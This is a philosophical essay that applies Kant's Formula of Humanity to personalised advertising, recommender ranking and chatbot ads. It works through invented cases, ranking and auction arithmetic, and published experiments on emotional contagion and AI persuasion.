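# Kantian Autonomy and Manipulation by Personalised Advertising and Recommendation

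## What respect for rational autonomy requires, and the objection it supports

Personalised persuasion means using data about an individual to choose the content, form or timing of a message to them. Advertisers do this when they pay a platform, such as a search engine or social network, to show an advertisement only to the users it expects to respond. Platforms also do it for themselves through recommender systems, which are programs that rank posts, videos or products for each user by predicted response. A platform can use a person's searches, viewing times and hours of activity to estimate things she never told anyone, such as whether she is lonely or worried about her looks.

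Some of these estimates concern what a person wants, and others concern an inferred weakness, a state or trait that makes someone easier to influence without good reasons. Critics who follow the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) object to personalised persuasion that works through such weaknesses. They think it fails to respect the person as a rational agent, someone able to weigh reasons and decide for herself, even when it does her no harm. Aylsworth and Castro (2024) make a related complaint about smartphones in *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*. They think the designers of many popular apps exploit well-known human vulnerabilities to attract users and make them form habits, and that this is a moral problem as well as a nuisance.

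### Four cases

The objection is easier to judge against particulars, so here are four invented cases.

- In the price ad, a shop advertises a pair of running shoes and truthfully states the price. The platform shows the advertisement to people who have searched for those shoes.
- In the low-mood ad, a cosmetics company advertises a skin cream and makes no false claim about it. The platform times the advertisement to moments when it infers that a user feels unattractive.
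- In the exercise prompt, a fitness app makes the same inference and uses the moment to send the user a suggestion that she exercise. She takes it up and is better off.
- In the late-night feed, a video company trains its recommender system to increase watch time. The system learns to show one user distressing videos after midnight, though nobody at the company chose this.

The low-mood ad and the exercise prompt rely on the same inference but affect the user's welfare differently. The price ad and the low-mood ad are both truthful, but the platform looks for different things before showing them. No person chose the message in the late-night feed.

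### Maxims and the Formula of Humanity

Kant begins moral judgement with the maxim, the principle on which someone acts, which states what the agent does, in what circumstances and for what end. Two advertisers could run the same skin-cream advertisement on different maxims. One means to reach people who are looking for a skin cream, so that they can compare it with others, while the other means to reach people who feel unattractive, so that they buy before the feeling passes. An observer who saw only the advertisement could not tell these advertisers apart, so a Kantian also needs to know whom it targets and why.

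Kant tests maxims against the categorical imperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he took it to bind all rational agents, whatever they desire. The most relevant of its several formulations here is the Formula of Humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:429). It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", in the translation used in the same encyclopedia's *Treating Persons as Means*.

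"Humanity" in this formula means the capacity to set ends, not the human species. Kant writes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), at 6:392, translated in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*: "The power of proposing to ourselves an end is the characteristic of humanity". A person with this capacity can adopt a goal, look for the means to it, compare it with her other goals and drop it if it no longer seems worth the trouble. Her desires do not determine her choice, since she can want the skin cream and still decide against it.

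Kant argues in *Groundwork* that others must respect this capacity because each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, something whose worth does not depend on its use to others. Every other rational being regards its existence in the same way and on the same ground, so the principle holds for all of us. An egoist will resist the last step, since she may value her own agency but deny that yours has any claim on her. Kantians reply that whatever supports her claim supports yours equally, because her rational agency is no different in kind from yours.

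That reply may not persuade a determined egoist. But the objection to platforms depends only on the claim that a person's capacity to set her own ends deserves respect from those who deal with her, even when they could do her some good by disregarding it, and not on Kant's whole argument.

Respect of this kind permits many ways of using people. Customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also gives the example of a politician who uses constituents' fear of crime to win support for spending on law enforcement, so a person can be used through her emotions as well as her labour. On one account in the entry, I use you when I intentionally do something to you or with you to achieve an end of mine, and I intend your presence or participation to contribute to that end. A shop that advertises shoes uses its customers in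 this sense, as every shop does. It is an open question whether a company also uses you when it merely processes information about you, but the objection doesn't depend on the answer, because the platforms in these cases also act on the user herself.

Kant forbids using someone *merely* as a means. His example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to being treated this way. Philosophers disagree about what "cannot" means here, and their readings lead to different conclusions about advertising.

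Two further features of Kant's view bear on platforms. He holds that we may not merely use a person even for a good end, so a surgeon may not take one unwilling person's organs to save five patients. He also thinks that we can fail to treat others as ends without using anyone, for instance by showing contempt for them.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant counts the happiness of others among the ends we have a duty to adopt. But he adds that they decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness, though we may decline to help with things we do not think belong to it. He also denies that we can make another person's perfection our end, because her perfection as a person consists in setting her own ends by her own idea of duty. If a company says it has improved its users' lives, a Kantian would therefore still ask whose idea of improvement it was pursuing.

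### Kant on orators who use weakness

Kant comes closest to discussing advertising in a footnote on public speaking in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He describes the orator's art as "using the weakness of people for one's own purposes" and says it deserves no respect, even if the purposes are good. Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, reads the passage as an attack on the rhetoric that German schools and universities taught in Kant's day. Serck-Hanssen attributes Kant's contempt to the technique's aim of turning listeners' minds into machines that automatically accept the orator's views. Kant's objection to exploiting weakness is useful to a modern critic because it does not depend on bad results.

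Still, the footnote alone does not establish the objection, because saying that an art deserves no respect is weaker than saying that it breaks the Formula of Humanity. Lemos (2025) links the two claims. On his reading, the bad orator promises to engage the audience's understanding but delivers an entertaining play of imagination instead, and this lying promise treats the audience merely as means. But then the wrong lies in deceit, and a truthful advertisement shown at a low moment does not obviously deceive. A critic of the low-mood ad must either find an implicit false promise in it or argue that the use of weakness is enough without one.

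Leeten thinks Kant despised any art of speech, even one that serves morality, because Kant believed that a doctrine of rhetoric inevitably leads to a mechanical use of language. He disagrees with Scott Stroud, who finds in Kant the materials for a rhetoric that moves people without manipulating them. If Leeten is right, Kant's standard would condemn much professional copywriting, truthful or not. Most people who object to advertising that targets people's weaknesses want a narrower conclusion, and they would need an argument for it that Kant's standard doesn't supply.

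### Moral and personal autonomy

People who write about platforms usually state the complaint in terms of autonomy, a word with two different meanings. Moral autonomy is Kant's own notion, in which the will gives itself the moral law. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which something outside the will's own lawgiving, such as an inclination, determines the will. Personal autonomy is the more familiar idea of governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as a trait that people can show in any part of their lives, not only in matters of moral obligation. It combines the capacity to rule oneself with deliberation that is free from manipulation by others.

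Moral autonomy is the wrong standard for judging an advertisement. Suppose someone sees the price ad, thinks it over for a week and buys the shoes because she likes them. She acts on inclination, and the moral law plays no part in her purchase. If the complaint against platforms were that they encourage people to act on inclination, it would apply equally to her purchase and to nearly every other. The low-mood ad leaves the user as able as before to recognise her duties and act on them, so if that ad is wrong, it must be for a reason other than harm to her moral autonomy.

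Most writers on platforms use "autonomy" to mean either personal autonomy or respect for humanity. Aylsworth and Castro combine the two. They borrow the word "heteronomy" to describe people driven by external forces, such as a woman who sits down to read a book and finds herself on Instagram. But the autonomy they want to protect is the ability to set and pursue one's own ends, which Kant calls humanity.

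A critic who says that manipulation is wrong because it undermines personal autonomy has to answer Sarah Buss, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Buss points out that manipulation leaves the target with a choice and typically depends on her making one. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject every manipulative influence, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of manipulation.

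Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs and pressure do diminish some kind of autonomy, because they leave a person less able to reach the ends she has set herself. This reply is fair where there are false beliefs or pressure, but it is harder to apply to a truthful advertisement that the user could scroll past. One advertisement also will not remove what the encyclopedia's entry on autonomy calls basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person, which most adults have.

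An appeal to humanity handles Buss's first point better. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation also describes, agrees that the target keeps her capacity to respond to reasons. He thinks the manipulator wrongs her by using her exercise of that capacity for his own ends. On this view, the fact that she made the choice herself is no defence, because her choosing is what the manipulator used. Renzo extends the argument to manipulation for the target's own good, where he says the manipulator still imposes on her the end that she should reach her goal.

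### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. Coercion gets her to act by leaving her no acceptable alternative, as a mugger does. Manipulation is provisionally defined here as influence that is neither of these and seems to work against the target's reasoning.

The last clause of that label is needed because much ordinary influence is neither argument nor force. People dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns show graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, even to people who already know the facts. Few of us would call either manipulation. Philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from other influence by asking whether it bypasses reason, tricks the target or puts pressure on her, but no definition has won general agreement.

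The encyclopedia distinguishes the identification question of which influences are manipulative from the evaluation question of why manipulation is wrong, when it is. The distinction matters in practice because if "manipulative" simply meant "wrongfully influential", nobody could call the low-mood ad manipulative without having already condemned it. Allen Wood recommends using the word to pick out objective facts about a situation, so that those facts can serve as reasons for condemning or approving.

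However, the answers constrain each other. If a critic defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, then argument is the only decent way to influence anyone. Kantians are especially at risk of reaching this conclusion, because Kant's picture of the rational agent can seem very intellectual and so seem to rule out any appeal to feeling. But a friend who tells you how much your behaviour hurt her is appealing to your feelings and also giving you an excellent reason to change. A sensible version of the objection therefore has to be about exploiting weakness rather than appealing to emotion in general.

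Harm does not seem to fully explain why manipulation is wrong, though it is the first answer most people would give. Manipulators often do harm their targets, and the harm makes matters worse. But people who find some nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions) manipulative do not withdraw that criticism when they learn that the target benefited. Welfare-based accounts, which judge manipulation by its effect on people's well-being, give harm a larger role. The Kantian objection starts from the conviction that something is wrong with manipulation regardless of its effects.

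### The objection in four lines

1. The platform influences a person through an inferred weakness.
2. Influence of this kind engages the weakness instead of offering the person reasons.
3. To influence a person in this way is to use her agency merely as a means.
4. So the platform wrongs her, whether or not it harms her.

The step from line 3 to line 4 relies on the Formula of Humanity. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and a defender of a particular advertisement or feed can dispute any of them.

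Premise 1 is an empirical claim. Testing it requires finding out what the system infers about its users and what the company built it to increase, then estimating how much the targeting changes what people do. If users buy no more skin cream at low moments than at other times, the platform has not influenced them through their weakness, though it may have tried to. Since Kant judges maxims, a failed attempt can still be objectionable, but that is a different and weaker charge than the one above.

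Deciding whether the influence is manipulation tests Premise 2, and the difficult words in that premise are "instead of". The low-mood ad tells the user that a product exists and perhaps what it costs, which she might want to know. The critic has to show that the ad works because of how she feels at that moment and that the information contributes little to its effect. In Claudia Mills's phrase, a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will serve as well as a good one if it moves the target.

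Premise 3 is the most Kantian of the three and needs the most argument. One question is whether the platform uses the person *merely* as a means, since all commerce uses people somehow. Another is who, if anyone, used the person when an algorithm selected the message. In the late-night feed, nobody adopted the maxim of showing a man distressing videos after midnight, and philosophers disagree about whether there can be manipulation without intent. A third question is whether the person accepts, or would accept, being influenced in this way. Sophie Gibert would reject the premise's whole approach. She argues that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some independent right. If she is correct, a critic of the low-mood ad must say which right it infringes.

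A comparison with a welfare-based judgement tests this conclusion. The exercise prompt is the most important case in that comparison, because it influences the user through the same inference as the low-mood ad but benefits them.

The more defensible reading of "wrongs" in line 4 is that the platform does a pro tanto wrong, one that other considerations may outweigh. Kant took the ban on mere use to be absolute, but few philosophers would call manipulation absolutely wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If the wrong is pro tanto, a sound objection gives the company a reason to stop and to look for another way of reaching the same user. It does not yet show that a legislature should forbid the practice, so the choice of a remedy, in product design or in law, has to wait until all four lines have been examined.

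## Finding out what the system infers and what it is built to increase

The Kantian objection starts from the factual claim that the platform influences a person through a weakness it has inferred. An assessor can rarely tell from the advertisement alone whether this is true, so they have to examine the system that chose it. Companies have published a fair amount about how such systems work in general, but far less about what they predict for any one person.

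### From a user's data to the next thing she sees

A platform first records what a user watches, likes, skips and shares, how long she stays and at what hour. It also takes in data from elsewhere. Instagram, which Meta owns, tells users that its advertising models may use their activity "on and off Meta technologies". Advertisers can also give Meta lists of their customers' email addresses and ask it to find other people who resemble those customers.

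The system uses these records to estimate what sort of user each person is. Sometimes it sorts people into named categories, as Instagram does with interests such as cooking or fitness. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* also lists a user's "Reels-watch-time group" (reels are short videos) among the signals that predict how long she will spend on a post. But often the estimates are unnamed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the published code of X (formerly Twitter), explains that X's model represents each viewer by a set of learned numbers combined with her recent activity. None of those numbers is labelled "lonely", even if they carry information that loneliness would explain.

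Next the system scores candidates. According to *Facebook Reels AI system*, which Meta updated in June 2026, the system gathers reels the user might like, and a lightweight model cuts them to between 10 and 100. Further models predict how long she will watch each reel and whether she will like it, hide it or go on to watch others. The system turns these predictions into a single score for each reel and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

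The system then uses her response as data for its next predictions. If a distressing video keeps a man watching at midnight, the record of his watching makes the model more likely to predict that he will spend a long time on similar videos the next night. Advertising works the same way. Instagram says its predictions improve as people view ads, click through and buy.

### What the ranking score rewards

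The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σ over actions *a* of [ weight(*a*) × P(*a* | *u*, *i*) ]

Here P(*a* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a*, such as liking or replying, if she sees this item. The weight is how much the company counts that action. Twitter released a formula of this form in 2023, the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

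X's newer code makes about sixty predictions about how a viewer will respond to each post. In the version that JOPR read, the predicted probability of a like is multiplied by 0.5, that of a reply by 5 and that of a report to the moderators by −234, and each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to the total. Because these weights apply to predictions about one viewer, they do not mean that one actual report cancels 468 actual likes.

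Suppose X must choose between showing a user a travel photographer's picture and a commentator's political insult. She follows both accounts but neither follows her back, so the higher weight X gives to replies between people who follow each other doesn't apply. In this invented example, the model predicts a 20% chance that she likes the photograph, a 1% chance that she replies to it and 10 seconds of viewing. For the insult it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply, a 0.02% chance of a report and 20 seconds of viewing. The photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19. The insult scores 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.30, so X chooses it even though the model predicts that she is five times as likely to like the photograph.

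X's real system uses many more terms than the example and then adjusts the result, for instance by lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author. But the example shows that the weights are the place to look for a company's purposes, because people at the company set them, whereas the model estimates the probabilities from data. The company can also change the weights at any time. Mick, who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026. An assessor who applies December's weights to a feed from August may therefore be judging a different feed from the one users saw.

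### The late-night feed in numbers

The company in the late-night feed rewards only watch time, so each video's score is the number of seconds the model predicts the user will watch. Suppose that at noon the model predicts 50 seconds for a calm video and 45 for a distressing one. The feed shows him the calm one. After midnight the model predicts 40 seconds for the calm video and 65 for the distressing one, so the feed shows him the distressing one.

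The model can learn the late-night pattern from the hour, the type of video and the man's viewing history, without a variable called "weakness". Real systems have such inputs. For example, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated in June 2026) lists the session's time stamp among the signals used to predict how long someone will look at a post. Facebook's model could therefore learn the same pattern, but this is not evidence that it has.

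The predicted 65 seconds do not prove that the man has a weakness either. He might be a nurse who finishes work at midnight, catches up on news of a war, and thinks the time well spent. The model could predict the same figure for an insomniac who wishes he could stop watching. The predictions can show that the hour changes which video holds his attention, but only evidence about the man himself can explain why.

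Facebook's Reels system already predicts how likely a user is to ask for less of a given kind of video. The video company could add the same prediction to its score, with a weight of −100. If the man has a 30% chance of asking for fewer distressing videos and a 2% chance of asking for fewer calm ones, the scores after midnight become 65 − 30 = 35 and 40 − 2 = 38. He now gets the calm video, even though the model's predictions about his viewing have not changed.

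Companies know that watch time is a poor guide to what people want. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) already described a mix of predictions, some from behaviour and some from surveys. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta published research on a further step in January 2026. Meta asks randomly chosen Facebook Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests and trains a model on the answers, because watch time and likes did not capture what people wanted to see. This brings the ranking closer to users' own ends, but a viewer may truthfully answer that a video about a plane crash matches his interests and still not want to be watching it at one in the morning.

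### How an auction can find the low moment

Advertisements usually reach the user through an auction, which runs each time there is a space to fill. *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, an older guide for advertisers, gives the rule:

total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + user value

The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the ad to this person will lead to the result the advertiser wants. User value covers the quality of the ad and people's reactions to it. Instagram's current explanation lists the same factors, calling the last "ad quality", but leaves out the arithmetic. It also confirms that the highest bidder does not always win. The advertiser chooses the result, such as a click or a sale, and Meta's *Bidding*, a page for software developers, describes how the company then automatically steers delivery towards it.

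Suppose a shoe shop bids $10 for a sale and the system estimates that this user has a 0.5% chance of buying, so the shop's ad has an expected value of 5 cents. A cosmetics company bids $8 for a sale of its cream. On an ordinary evening, the system estimates a 0.4% chance that she will buy the cream, so that ad has an expected value of 3.2 cents, and the shoe ad wins if both ads have the same user value. On another evening, when she has been taking photographs of herself and deleting them, the estimate for the cream rises to 0.9%. The cream ad then has an expected value of 7.2 cents and wins.

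The cosmetics company in this example asked only for sales, but the auction showed its ad to users when they felt unattractive. The quality score would probably not prevent this. Instagram describes it as measuring feedback from people who view or hide the ad, along with faults such as sensationalised language and engagement bait, which a truthful and tasteful advertisement for skin cream does not have.

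### Telling three practices apart

People who judge these systems tend to group together practices that require different evidence. One such practice is matching content to an interest the user has stated. The user who saw the price ad had searched for running shoes, and the platform used that search to target her. Its records should show the search and the rule that connected it to the ad.

To target a weakness deliberately, somebody must choose that weakness as a reason to send the message. The low-mood ad is an example. So is the exercise prompt, because the fitness app still looks for a weakness even though the prompt has a good purpose. Evidence of such a choice is in campaign settings, sales presentations, product plans and emails.

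Sometimes people choose only an outcome for a model to increase, such as watch time or sales, and the model learns from its training data that a weakness predicts that outcome. The late-night feed works this way, and so did the auction on the evening of the deleted photographs. Nobody will have written an email about the weakness, so an assessor has to compare what the system selects for the same user when signs of the weakness are present and when they are absent.

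A critic who sees a troubling pattern in a feed can wrongly infer that somebody planned it, and a company that finds no plan in its files can wrongly conclude that it exploited nobody. Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a man searches for help to stop gambling and then sees an advertisement for a casino. The advertisement matches the word "gambling" in his search, but his stated interest was in stopping. The practice also begins to look deliberate once staff discover what a model has learned and decide not to change it.

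X is a real example similar to the late-night feed. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their values and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed chosen by the algorithm. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Epstein's explanation is that people reply to posts that anger them and the algorithm gives replies heavy weight. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed this in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He named the reply predictor as the largest contributor to "ragebait", or posts that provoke angry responses.

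People at X wanted replies, and it seems that nobody there needed to want angry users for this to happen. It is less clear whether the algorithm was exploiting a weakness, since someone who answers a claim she thinks false may be reasoning well. The study does establish a gap between what people respond to and what they say they care about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) provides similar evidence. When participants ordered their feeds by values they had chosen, the new order had no correlation with the engagement-based order.

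Bier added that X had since given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced the ragebait. In the code that JOPR read, apparently the same change adds 15 to a weight of 5, making it four times as large. The change may still have reduced the ragebait, but an assessor should rely on the code rather than the announcement.

### The Facebook document of 2017

The best-known allegation of deliberate targeting concerns teenagers. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a confidential 23-page Facebook document about identifying "moments when young people need a confidence boost". It reported that Facebook was letting advertisers reach Australians as young as 14 at their most vulnerable, including when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document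 reveals* listed other emotional states from the document, including "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" and "stupid", and reported that Facebook monitored posts and pictures in real time to detect them.

Facebook called the premise of the story misleading. Its *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* stated that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". Facebook said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It did accept that the document existed, as Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* noted, and that the research had not gone through the company's normal review.

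Both sides agree that Facebook had research on young people's emotional states and that an advertiser received it. They disagree about whether anyone could buy advertising aimed at those states. Facebook flatly denies this, and a newspaper's description of a leaked document is not enough to settle the question. The document is good evidence that Facebook was interested in inferring weakness and thought the results would interest an advertiser, but weak evidence that any particular teenager saw an ad because she felt worthless.

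The denial is also narrower than it sounds. An advertiser that learns from aggregated data when teenagers tend to feel low can buy ads at those times without identifying any of them. A company with no tool for emotional targeting can also run an auction in which the estimated action rate rises when a user is unhappy. The published record does not show that Facebook's auction did this in 2017, but an assessor who checks only whether advertisers can select an emotion from a menu would miss this effect if it occurred.

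### Chatbot conversations and advertising in late 2026

A feed has to infer from behaviour that someone feels unattractive, but a person may tell an AI assistant directly. In 2026 those conversations became a basis for selling advertisements, and OpenAI now shows ads in ChatGPT to users of its Free and low-cost Go plans. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns, and the system then runs an auction and places the winning ad.

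Reports differ on how much of a user's history OpenAI uses to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes ads based on the topic of the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, writing for a Brazilian newspaper, reports that OpenAI uses chat history. They are probably describing different settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union includes a personalised mode, which uses earlier chats and requires the user's consent, and a generic mode. There is also a free option without ads, with additional restrictions.

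The generic mode deserves more suspicion than its name suggests, because it still uses the context of the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. If a woman has just typed that she looks terrible in every photograph, the current chat contains all the information needed to target her with the low-mood ad. The policy does not show that OpenAI selects ads by mood, but turning off personalisation would not rule it out.

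Advertisers can also use their own lists to reach particular ChatGPT users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) recounts how the news site 404 Media placed ads in ChatGPT and found that an advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched, and that aiming ads at the people on a list requires at least 25,000 matched users. The threshold makes it hard to single out one person, but it would not stop a lender from aiming ads at 25,000 customers who have missed payments.

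OpenAI has stated limits on sensitive matters, but they change. Teixeira reports that OpenAI restricts ads to adults, regulates which products may appear, and says it does not share personal data with advertisers. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was allowing some ads for health and financial products, and that its rules had changed four times since March. Rules about products are a poor substitute for rules about inferences. If a system shows someone a skin cream ad because it infers that they are in a low mood, the ad is objectionable because of its timing, even though the product is harmless.

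Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and advertisements. It promised not to personalise ads using conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health and ethnic origin. People most fear exposure or discrimination on these subjects. Loneliness, poor impulse control and worry about one's looks are not on the list, unless Meta counts them as health.

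Much of what companies promise concerns who sees the data. Someone who objects to manipulation wants to know what the company itself does with the data, because a platform can use a person's secrets against them without disclosing those secrets to anyone else.

### Facts an assessor must obtain

Published documents will supply only some of these. When X released an earlier version of its code in 2026, researchers complained that it lacked the transparency they needed (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X has since published its weights, but an assessor cannot learn from them what the model predicted for one man at midnight. She will need the company's internal records or an experiment for that and for most of the list below.

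- The data that the system used about this user, including chats, activity on other sites and lists from advertisers, and the privacy settings in force at the time.
- Any category, score or signal that stands for a mood, a habit or a vulnerable time, whatever the company calls it.
- The outcome that the system was built to increase, with the weights on the day the user saw the item.
- For an advertisement, the audience and goal that the advertiser chose, and what the platform's sales staff told it about users' states.
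- The system's predictions for the same user and item with the suspicious signal changed, for instance at noon instead of midnight.
- What the company's staff knew about the pattern, when they learned of it and what they did.
- What the user did in response, and what she says she wanted. Whether the targeting changed her behaviour needs a separate measurement.

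## Judging how much targeting changes what people do

In the skin-cream auction, the system estimated a 0.4% chance that the user would buy the cream on an ordinary evening and a 0.9% chance on the evening when she felt unattractive. Those are estimates of what she will do if she sees the ad, and she might have bought the cream without it, so they do not measure the ad's effect.

Suppose that 0.7% of users in her low mood would buy the cream anyway, against 0.2% on an ordinary evening. The ad then adds 0.2 percentage points on both evenings, and the system has merely found people who were about to buy. But if only 0.5% of users in a low mood would buy it anyway, the ad adds 0.4 points at the low moment, twice what it adds on an ordinary evening. An assessor therefore needs a difference between two differences:

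extra effect of the low mood = (share who buy with the ad − share who buy without it, in a low mood) − (share who buy with the ad − share who buy without it, on an ordinary evening)

This is zero in the first version of the example and 0.2 points in the second. If it is zero, the ad may still sell skin cream, but there is little reason to think it works through the user's mood.

Researchers can't observe the same person on the same evening both with and without an ad, so they estimate the ad's effect by comparing groups of people. The comparison is most trustworthy when people are assigned to messages at random. Most of the well-known experiments measure something close to this effect rather than the effect itself, so the meaning of each result depends on what the experiment compared.

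### Two early experiments on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe two parallel experiments. In one, the feed left out some of the friends' posts with positive words, and in the other, some of those with negative words. Each experiment had its own comparison group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

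People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but only by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Removing negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average, so this is a very small shift.)

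Random assignment supports the claim that the feed changed what people wrote. The experiment gives weaker support to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's conclusion, in *Manipulation*, that Facebook "did indeed have power over the emotions of its users". The researchers counted words and did not measure feelings, and a person may write less cheerfully because her friends have set a sombre tone. Facebook also picked people by their user ID, not because it thought them easy to influence, so the experiment is evidence about the content of a feed and has little to do with targeting.

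The public controversy was mostly about consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues came closer to the case of the low-mood ad by running real advertisements, including some for a beauty retailer, and counting clicks and purchases. They used people's Facebook likes to find audiences who were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and showed each audience ads written for its own personality and ads written for the opposite one. Across three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, matching ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more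 purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ads.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that people had not been randomly assigned to ads. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members of each audience saw an ad, and it aims to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people.

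An invented example shows how much this could matter. Half of an audience buys 2% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time, whichever ad they see. An ad shown equally to both halves has a sales rate of 1.25%. If the system shows a second ad to four people from the keener half for every one from the other half, that ad has a sales rate of 1.7%. The second ad appears to work 36% better, although the two ads are equally persuasive.

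Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, since the algorithm would have had to favour the matching ad in audiences with opposite personalities. But arguing that a bias is unlikely is a poor substitute for random assignment, so the figures of 40% and 50% should not be quoted as if they came from a randomised trial.

### What personal data adds to an argument

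Chatbots make the random assignment easier, because a researcher can give a language model a person's details or withhold them and keep everything else the same. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

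The result that attracted the most attention compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. Participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4. However, both the persuader and the data differ in this comparison, so it cannot isolate the effect of the data. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) announced in *Author Correction* that they had found a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the observations) from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. Anyone who cites the 2025 article as proof that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive is relying on that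 error. But the correction does not show that the data made no difference. The study was too small to tell, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling of the odds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, had a large enough sample to answer this question. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. To personalise conversations, the researchers sometimes told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why, in the participant's own words. In other versions, they trained the model on such information and nine demographic and political facts, or trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

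On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Instructing a model to offer facts and evidence, which took no account of the individual, added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the average gain from personalisation.

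The chatbot fitted its arguments to people's opinions and backgrounds. If a woman explains that she opposes a policy because of its cost, and the chatbot replies with an argument about cost, it has addressed her reasons, as a considerate human opponent would. The small effect is therefore mainly evidence about this kind of personalisation, and only weak evidence about what happens when a system waits until someone is lonely before trying to persuade them.

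Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a language model that used personal information in debates was less persuasive than a plain one. A version that combined personal information with fabricated statistics did best, so some of its success may be due to deception. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports more favourable results for messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological traits, including some product advertisements. But it measured attitudes and intentions, and many people who say they intend to buy something never do.

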